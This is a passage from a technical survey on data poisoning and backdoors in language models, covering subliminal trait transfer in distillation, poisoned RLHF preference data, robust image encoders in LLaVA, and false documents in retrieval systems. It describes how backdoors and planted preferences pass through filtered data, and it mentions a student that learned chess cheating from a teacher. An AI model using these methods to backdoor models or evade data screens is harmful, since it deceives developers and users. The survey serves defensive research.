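|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, same model | 0.5 | 3.0 | 9.0 | 69.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-0.6B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 6.5 | 19.0 |
| Gemma-4B, same model | 2.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 85.5 |
| Gemma-4B, Gemma-2B | 2.0 | 0.0 | 2.5 | 56.5 |

Training the student on the teacher's text alone transferred almost none of the backdoor. If a word raises the chance of a refusal from one in a million to one in a thousand, the teacher will still almost never write a refusal, but a student trained to copy the teacher's probabilities learns from the increase every time the word appears. Someone who buys generated text from a commercial model is therefore less exposed to this kind of backdoor than someone who distils a downloaded model using its probabilities. The buyer is still exposed to faults like the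 Gibble advertisement, which transferred through text almost as well as through probabilities.

### Traits carried by unrelated data

A trait can pass from one model to another through data that does not mention it, so filtering the generated data for bad answers may not remove it. Alex Cloud and colleagues described this effect, subliminal learning, in July 2025. They instructed a teacher model to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded any output that mentioned the trait and trained a fresh copy of the same model, the student, on the rest. The student named owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before, according to the summary in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026). Misaligned behaviour also passed through number lists.

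The explanation that Cloud and colleagues gave depends on the teacher and student starting from the same weights $\theta_0$. In outline, suppose that the teacher's weights are $\theta_0+\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is a small change that produces the trait. For any input, the outputs of the two models then differ by about $J\Delta$, where the matrix $J$ describes how the outputs respond to each weight. If the student takes one gradient step to reduce the squared difference, with learning rate $\eta$, its weights change by $\eta J^\top J\Delta$. Comparing this step with the teacher's change gives

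$$\Delta^\top\big(\eta J^\top J\Delta\big)=\eta\,\|J\Delta\|^2\;\ge\;0$$

The student's step therefore never points away from the teacher's change, whether the input is about owls or numbers. If the student starts from different weights from the teacher's, its outputs depend on its weights differently, and the argument no longer applies. Consistent with this, Cloud and colleagues found no transfer from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model.

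Later work tested how far the effect extends. Gisler and colleagues had teachers paraphrase sentences instead of writing numbers, and discarded paraphrases that changed the meaning. The student's preference for dolphins rose by 19.1 points, and by 18.1 points even when every sentence insulted dolphins. However, the effect was strong for only two of the five animals tested. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) reports that 53 of 56 students trained on numbers alone also came to represent unrelated pictures as closer to the teacher's trait.

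Backdoors can also pass from teacher to student this way. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher to answer in French whenever the prompt contained a woman's name, then had it write number lists. Students trained to match its probabilities on about 90,000 lists answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with female names and on none of the others. Students trained on the text alone needed 4.5 million lists, and their rate peaked at 17.0%. Like Mansurov and colleagues' work, this suggests that text is the weaker channel. In another experiment, a student trained on number lists from a teacher that cheated at chess tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model.

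Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, attribute it to LoRA, a common method that freezes a model's weights and trains a small number of added ones. In their tests, the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the instructions placed before each prompt. One student named wolves 50.4% of the time with the instructions used in training and 12.9% without them, close to its original 8.9%.

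In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) did obtain transfer while training all the weights of a small model. Transfer also occurred between models with different initial weights, but it was much weaker. Among students trained on number lists, 97% of those that shared the teacher's base model ended with a stronger preference than any control student, by a median of 35.3 points. When both the initial weights and the order of the training data differed, the figures were 19% and 0.8 points.

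When students trained on the teacher's probabilities, Tang and colleagues saw no consistent advantage for students that matched the teacher. These probabilities included those of the animals' names, which explains part of the transfer. When they left out the names, almost nothing transferred between one pair of models of different sizes. Shared initial weights therefore make subliminal learning from number lists much stronger, but using models with different initial weights does not guarantee safety.

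Ordinary text is even riskier. Draganov and colleagues instructed Gemma-3-12B to favour a chosen subject while giving short answers to everyday questions, then removed every answer in which a filter detected the preference. When the subject was Ronald Reagan, training on the remaining answers made Llama-3.1-8B name him in 74% of answers to questions about its favourites, and Qwen3-14B in 96%, compared with 0% after training on clean answers. Having another model rewrite all the answers did not stop the attack, nor did a filter designed with full knowledge of how it worked. Unlike the attack by Souly and colleagues, this one depended on the share of poisoned examples rather than their number, so mixing in clean data should weaken it.

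Anthropic researchers likewise reported in October 2026 that generated data can pass a safety screen and still misalign the model trained on it.

Since the data may look harmless, it is better to examine the teacher, the model that produced it. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) found that the teacher determines the direction of the shift in a student's behaviour, while the data determines its size. Gisler and colleagues suggest recording which model produced each dataset and testing that model for unwanted traits. Draganov and colleagues also tried questioning the trained student. This sometimes exposed the attack, but worked less well when the student showed the planted preference only after a password.

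### Models that score answers

A teacher can also influence a student by marking its work. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to score the answer they prefer above the other. A language model then trains to write answers that the reward model scores highly. For a prompt $x$ with a chosen answer $y_c$ and a rejected answer $y_r$, the reward model $r$ usually minimises

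$$-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r)\big)$$

where $\sigma$ turns the difference between the scores into a probability. An attacker who swaps the two answers reverses the sign of the difference, so training rewards the answer that people would reject.

Poison in a reward model's training data can reach the language model trained with it. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (2023), the attacker poisoned the comparisons used to train the reward model so that it gave high scores to harmful answers when a trigger was present. The language model then gave harmful answers to triggered prompts, but only if the attacker had poisoned at least 5% of the data. That is a much higher requirement than the 250 documents that suffice in pretraining. *GREAT* (2025) gives a range of 1% to 5% for earlier attacks on preference data. More poison made the 2023 attack more effective in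 two ways. It made the reward model more confident, and it put the trigger into more of the prompts used to train the language model, which gave that model more chances to learn that harmful answers earned a reward.

Testing the reward model on clean preference pairs does not reveal the poisoning. *Best-of-Venom* (2024) poisoned preference data to make language models mention a chosen subject favourably or unfavourably, and the poisoned reward models were as accurate on clean pairs as the unpoisoned ones. Reward models may also be unusually easy to corrupt. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) studied emergent misalignment, in which narrow training on bad examples worsens behaviour in unrelated areas, and found reward models far more affected than language models trained on the same 1,000 pairs. The paper had to measure the two kinds of model differently, so the size of the gap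 is uncertain.

In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to find poor, unusual answers that a reward model scored highly. Adding these answers to the reward model's training data made RLHF more stable and made the reward model harder to exploit with answers that score well without being good. The method addresses the reward model's mistakes on unfamiliar answers, not false preferences in its training data.

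The search might catch some poison if it happened to find the answers that the attacker had promoted. For a backdoor, the search would have to include the trigger. The developer would also need a way to recognise a promoted answer as bad without relying on the poisoned comparisons. That could be hard because an advertisement inside a good summary is neither unusual nor obviously poor.

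## Robustness when models run one after another

In the photograph assistant described at the start, a language model writes its reply from an image encoder's representation of the picture. Similarly, a retriever picks documents for a language model to read, and a detector reports objects to the program that steers a car. Adversarially training the first model makes the whole system robust only if the second model can tolerate the changes that remain in the first model's output.

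### When two robust stages make a robust chain

Call the first stage $g$ and the second $h$. The chain gives the same answer for every input within $\varepsilon$ of $x$ if there is a distance $r$ for which both of these hold:

$$\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon\;\Rightarrow\;\|g(x')-g(x)\|\le r$$

$$\|z-g(x)\|\le r\;\Rightarrow\;h(z)=h(g(x))$$

The first line means that no allowed change to the input moves the first stage's output by more than $r$. The second means that the second stage gives the same answer for everything within $r$ of the first stage's original output. This composition condition is sufficient but not necessary, because an attacker may be able to reach only a small part of the ball of radius $r$.

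A classifier can keep its label under attack and still violate the condition in the first line. Suppose an attack lowers a detector's probability for "pedestrian" from 95% to 55%. The label is still right, so a test of robust accuracy counts this as a success. But a planner that brakes only when the probability exceeds 60% no longer brakes. If the detector passed on only the label, its output would not have changed, and the condition would hold with $r=0$. The problem arises when the next stage uses the numbers behind the label, as a language model does with an encoder's output.

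Small changes can also grow along the chain. A stage's Lipschitz constant is the largest factor by which the stage can magnify a change in its input. With constants of 2 and 50, a change of 0.01 can become 0.02 after the first stage and 1 after the second. To guarantee a final change of at most 0.1 without altering the second stage, a developer would have to cut the first constant from 2 to 0.2. The product of the constants is only an upper limit on the total magnification, since the second stage may be insensitive to the changes that the first one magnifies.

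### Robust image encoders in vision-language models

The best evidence that robustness can pass along a chain comes from CLIP, an encoder that OpenAI trained on 400 million pictures with captions. CLIP gives a picture and a matching text similar representations, and vision-language models such as LLaVA use it as their first stage. Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, made the encoder robust with a method called FARE and put it back into LLaVA without retraining anything else. If $g_0$ is the original encoder, FARE trains the new one with

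$$\min_g\sum_i\;\max_{\|x'-x_i\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\|g(x')-g_0(x_i)\|_2^2$$

The search looks for the altered picture whose representation is furthest from the original encoder's representation of the clean picture. Training then adjusts the new encoder to move that representation closer to the original encoder's. The allowed alterations include leaving the picture unchanged, so the new encoder's output on clean pictures also stays close to the original. The language model can therefore use the new encoder without retraining.

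The objective directly addresses the first line of the composition condition. If the largest distance the search can produce for a picture is $d$, then by the triangle inequality no allowed change moves the new encoder's output by more than $2d$. The second line, the language model's tolerance, has no such guarantee and has to be measured by experiment.

The training needs no labels. It took two epochs on ImageNet, or about 0.2% of the computing used to train the original CLIP. The table gives LLaVA's average score on two captioning and two question-answering datasets. TeCoA is an earlier method that trains the encoder to match altered pictures with their class names.

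| Encoder in LLaVA | Clean pictures | Attack budget 2 | Attack budget 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 76.2 | 2.25 | 1.0 |
| TeCoA, trained with a budget of 4 | 55.2 | 33.1 | 24.0 |
| FARE, trained with a budget of 2 | 71.1 | 33.2 | 20.1 |
| FARE, trained with a budget of 4 | 65.0 | 36.2 | 26.3 |

These averages mix percentages of correct answers with a caption score that can exceed 100, so they are useful only for comparing rows. At a budget of 4, the system fails almost completely without FARE but keeps about 40% of its clean score with it. FARE also lowers the clean score by 11 points and makes LLaVA more likely to report objects that are not in the picture.

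Protection was much better when the attacker wanted the model to output one exact sentence, such as advice to sell stocks or a link to a website. In 150 trials at a budget of 4, the attack succeeded every time against the original encoder and never against FARE trained with the same budget. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Malik, Naseer and Khan, 2026) later reported that such attacks largely succeed against FARE when the attacker's budget is 8.

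All of these attacks altered pictures at test time, and the same is true of every experiment on robust encoders below.

### Why the representation matters more than the label

Several successors to FARE add information from text. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) introduces QT-AFT, which uses detailed captions to guide the adversarial training. *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces DAFT, which pulls an altered picture's representation towards its own caption and away from the most similar wrong one. At a budget of 4, LLaVA's average caption score was 32.7 with DAFT, compared with 30.6 with FARE, and its share of correct answers was 24.5%, compared with 23.6%. Its scores on clean pictures were slightly lower with DAFT.

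Cui, Guan and Zhang (2026) introduce a third successor, TRAG, in *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models*. FARE penalises movement of the representation equally in every direction. TRAG first measures how CLIP's text encoder responds to small changes in a set of class names, then penalises movement most in the directions of those responses, because movement there is most likely to change which texts match the picture.

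Cui and colleagues placed seven robust encoders in LLaVA and changed nothing else. The table shows five of them, trained and attacked with a budget of 2. The first column of figures gives each encoder's robust accuracy as a standalone classifier, averaged over 16 datasets. The other columns give LLaVA's results on COCO captions and VQAv2 questions.

| Encoder | Classifier, attacked (%) | Captions, clean | Captions, attacked | Answers, attacked (%) |
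|---|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA | 39.99 | 101.94 | 40.41 | 40.92 |
| AGFT | 46.78 | 102.91 | 38.43 | 39.50 |
| FARE | 45.03 | 115.67 | 70.05 | 50.74 |
| QT-AFT | 45.36 | 117.91 | 71.31 | 49.90 |
| TRAG | 49.54 | 116.15 | 73.47 | 51.14 |

AGFT trains the encoder to preserve the probabilities CLIP assigns when matching a picture to a list of texts. The resulting classifier was slightly more robust than FARE's, but LLaVA's caption score under attack was 32 points lower with AGFT than with FARE. A developer who chose between the two encoders by robust accuracy would therefore have picked the worse one for captioning under attack. The language model uses the whole representation, while AGFT protects only the part that decides between the listed texts.

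The distance a representation moves is also an incomplete measure. In tests on a smaller CLIP, attacked pictures ended up further from their original representations with TRAG than with FARE (an average squared distance of 0.271 against 0.194), but TRAG kept more of the original encoder's correct answers under attack (46.3% against 39.7%). The composition condition treats all directions of movement alike, while a real second stage is sensitive only to some.

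Robustness to small pixel changes may not extend to other changes. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) tested robust versions of CLIP on natural variation in pictures and found that they did worse than the ordinary encoder in most cases.

Most of this work uses LLaVA-1.5, a 2023 model. *What Makes VLMs Robust?* (2026) defends the newer Qwen3-VL by adjusting how its encoder processes images, without changing any weights. The defense raised the model's captioning score under attack from 28.7% to 76.7% and its question-answering score from 37.9% to 73.8%. The undefended model's scores were far from zero, so this attack was probably weaker than the ones that broke LLaVA.

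### Training the later stages too

Keeping a new encoder close to the original avoids retraining but limits how robust the encoder can become. Malik and colleagues removed this restriction. They took an encoder that other researchers had trained adversarially on a huge collection of captioned pictures, and trained LLaVA's later stages (the language model and the layer connecting it to the encoder) to work with it. In some versions, they trained these stages adversarially too. The table gives average scores, with a strong attack at a budget of 8.

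| Encoder and training of later stages | Captions, clean | Captions, attacked | Answers, clean (%) | Answers, attacked (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP, standard | 100.3 | 1.1 | 54.5 | 0 |
| Original CLIP, adversarial | 54.8 | 0 | 36.5 | 0 |
| FARE, standard | 87.6 | 13.0 | 48.5 | 14.2 |
| Large-scale robust encoder, standard | 96.1 | 41.6 | 51.9 | 25.9 |
| Large-scale robust encoder, adversarial | 92.1 | 43.5 | 49.4 | 30.2 |

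The large-scale encoder beat FARE on both clean and attacked pictures. Malik and colleagues attribute the gain mainly to very large-scale adversarial training on pictures paired with text, which few developers could afford to repeat. Unlike FARE, the encoder did not have to stay close to CLIP's original representations, but that alone does not explain the gain, because another encoder without this constraint, trained adversarially only on ImageNet, did worse than FARE.

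When the encoder was fragile, adversarial training of the later stages gave no protection and nearly halved the clean caption score. The composition condition suggests that this happens because the encoder can lose information the later stages need. If a small change to a dog picture can give it the same representation as a cat picture, the language model has to give the same answer for both, and training the later stages cannot restore the distinction. With a robust encoder, the same training raised the share of correct answers under attack by more than four points. It worked best when the encoder's weights stayed fixed. Updating them as well lowered the caption score under attack from 43.5 to 35.1.

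Malik and colleagues also compared the representation of each attacked picture with that of the clean one, after the connecting layer. The cosine similarity was 0.53 with the original CLIP and about 0.95 in their most robust system. Adding random noise to each incoming picture raised the similarity with the original CLIP to 0.71 and brought the undefended LLaVA up to the level of robust models, even when the attacker allowed for noise in general. This defence adds almost no computation, but it does not hold against an attacker who knows everything about it.

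### Proving that a chain is robust

*End-to-end Robustness for Sensing-Reasoning Machine Learning Pipelines* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) studies chains with a "sensing" stage of several neural networks and a "reasoning" stage that combines their outputs using logical rules. It proves limits on how far an input change can move the chain's final probability, using a graded version of the composition condition. If an allowed change to the input moves each sensor's probability by at most a known amount, and shifts within those amounts change the final probability by at most $C$, then the input change moves the final probability by at most $C$.

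Yang and colleagues show that checking the robustness of a reasoning stage is at least as hard as computing its output probabilities, which is intractable in general. Their method therefore assumes the developer can compute these probabilities exactly, as is possible for small or simply structured sets of rules. The resulting limits are exact for one type of tree-structured network.

The method was tested on pictures of 18 kinds of primate. Each of 25 sensors recognised either one kind, such as gorillas, or a larger group, such as apes. Under the rules, for example, every gorilla is an ape and no ape is a monkey. Suppose an attack makes the gibbon sensor respond to a picture of a gorilla. The great-ape sensor still responds, and nothing can be both a gibbon and a great ape, so the reasoning stage lowers the probability that the picture shows a gibbon.

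The table shows the percentage of predictions that Yang and colleagues could prove correct under attack. The attacker could change each picture by at most 0.5, measured over the whole picture with pixel values from 0 to 1.

| Share of sensors attacked | 10 | 20 | 30 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With rules | 82.9 | 74.1 | 69.1 | 55.8 |
| Without rules | 47.6 | 47.5 | 47.4 | 46.4 |

A second stage can therefore correct errors from the first as well as magnify them. The advantage shrinks as the attacker reaches more sensors, and it is optimistic to assume the attacker can reach only some of them when they all receive the same image. The rules also cannot distinguish a gorilla from a chimpanzee if the attack completely defeats the gorilla sensor, because both are great apes.

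These guarantees cover only test-time attacks. Rules might also expose a poisoned sensor whose output conflicts with the others, but Yang and colleagues did not test this. Their experiment built each group's training set from its members' training pictures, so poisoned gorilla pictures could have reached the ape sensor too.

### Weaknesses that robust components share

Adding a second robust encoder as a check on the first helps only if the two fail on different pictures. In July 2026, Wang, Zheng and colleagues reported in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* that robust encoders often fail on the same pictures. They built four versions of LLaVA that differed only in the encoder, made adversarial pictures against one version and tested them on the other three. The table gives attack success rates in per cent at a budget of 4. SimCLIP is another robust encoder that stays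 close to the original CLIP.

| Pictures made against | Original CLIP | FARE | TeCoA | SimCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 35.0 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| FARE | 2.2 | 13.8 | 7.0 | 11.6 |
| TeCoA | 0.8 | 6.4 | 13.8 | 6.2 |
| SimCLIP | 2.4 | 11.8 | 6.0 | 12.8 |

Pictures made against FARE fooled the SimCLIP system 11.6% of the time, almost as often as pictures made against SimCLIP itself. If the two systems failed independently, at rates of 13.8% and 12.8%, both would fail on about 1.8% of pictures, but the actual overlap could be as high as 11.6%. An attacker can also prepare pictures on a publicly available robust encoder and use them against a company's private system.

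The attack was fairly weak, since it fooled even the original CLIP system only 35% of the time. A stronger attack might give different proportions.

The pattern was more serious for purifiers, which clean a picture before an ordinary classifier processes it. An attack designed without the purifiers mostly failed, but one designed using a single purifier succeeded between 58% and 96% of the time against eight others, including 82% against JPEG compression. JPEG compression works better against unlearnable examples, whose makers have to act before the defender does.

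### From a wrong detection to a wrong action

In a driving system, fooling the detector matters only if it changes what the car does. Suppose a car travels at 15 metres per second, needs 28 metres to stop, and can recognise a stop sign from 60 metres. At 20 frames per second, the detector processes about 42 frames before the car must brake. Suppose also that the planner brakes once the detector reports the sign in three consecutive frames.

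If an attack hides the sign in half of the frames, chosen independently, the chance that the car fails to brake in time is only about 3%, but it rises to about 96% if the attack hides the sign in nine frames out of ten. The detector's error rate less than doubles, while the risk of missing the stop rises about thirtyfold. Errors in real frames are not independent, because a sticker that hides the sign in one frame is likely to hide it in the next, so an attack that works in half of the frames could easily hide the sign throughout the last half. Tests of whether an attack is dangerous or a defence sufficient therefore have to include the tracker, the planner and the movement of the car as well as the detector.

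The same calculation applies to a poisoned detector. A backdoor that makes the detector miss stop signs bearing a certain sticker is likely to work in nearly every frame, so waiting for repeated detections would give little protection.

### Poisoned documents in a retrieval system

An attacker can make a language model with a retriever give false answers without touching any training data, by adding false documents to the collection that the system searches. The language model then reads these documents at run time. As in data poisoning, the attacker corrupts stored data in advance, but retraining either model on clean data would not remove the false documents.

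The share of poisoned documents in the collection is a poor measure of the language model's exposure to them. Five false documents in a collection of a million make up 0.0005% of it, but if the retriever passes on ten documents and all five are among them, they make up half of what the language model reads.

Adversarial training of the retriever can keep small changes in wording from affecting which documents it selects. But a false document written to answer the user's question is relevant, so a robust retriever should select it. A language model that is robust to small changes in its documents will then repeat the false claim, however the attacker words it. The answer can be wrong even if both stages meet the composition condition, because the condition covers only altered versions of an existing input, and the attacker has supplied a new one.

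Having the language model answer from each document separately and then take a vote gives some protection. As with the earlier voting ensembles, each false document reduces the right answer's lead by at most two votes. If eight of ten documents support the right answer and one supports a wrong one, the lead is seven, so the right answer still wins after an attacker replaces three of the documents with false ones. Voting doesn't protect against an attacker who can replace all ten.

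### Poison in a later stage

The composition condition takes both models as given, but poisoning changes the models themselves. Suppose a system has three separately trained stages, each with an independent 10% chance of being poisoned, and one poisoned stage is enough to compromise the whole. The chance of compromise is

$$1-0.9^3=27.1\%$$

If the developer makes the first stage completely immune, the chance is still 19%, because the training data for the other two hasn't changed. Independence is also a strong assumption. If all three stages trained on the same scraped pictures, they might all be poisoned or all be clean, and the chance would be closer to 10%.

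A robust encoder that stays frozen might still protect the language model from small changes to its training images. In the transfer experiment of Geiping and colleagues, the frozen layers probably protected the retrained last layer in the same way. The encoder would not help against false captions or poisoned text.

The encoder can also introduce poison into the pipeline. An encoder trained with FARE would copy any fault in the original encoder's output on clean images. A backdoor with a visible trigger may well survive too, because adversarial training's search for perturbations is unlikely to produce the trigger.

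None of these predictions has direct experimental support. Nobody appears to have poisoned the training data of one stage in a complete chain and measured whether adversarial training of another stage protects the final output. Researchers could run a basic test by training LLaVA's language model on the same poisoned pictures twice, once with the original CLIP encoder and once with a robust one, and comparing how often each system gives the attacker's answer.
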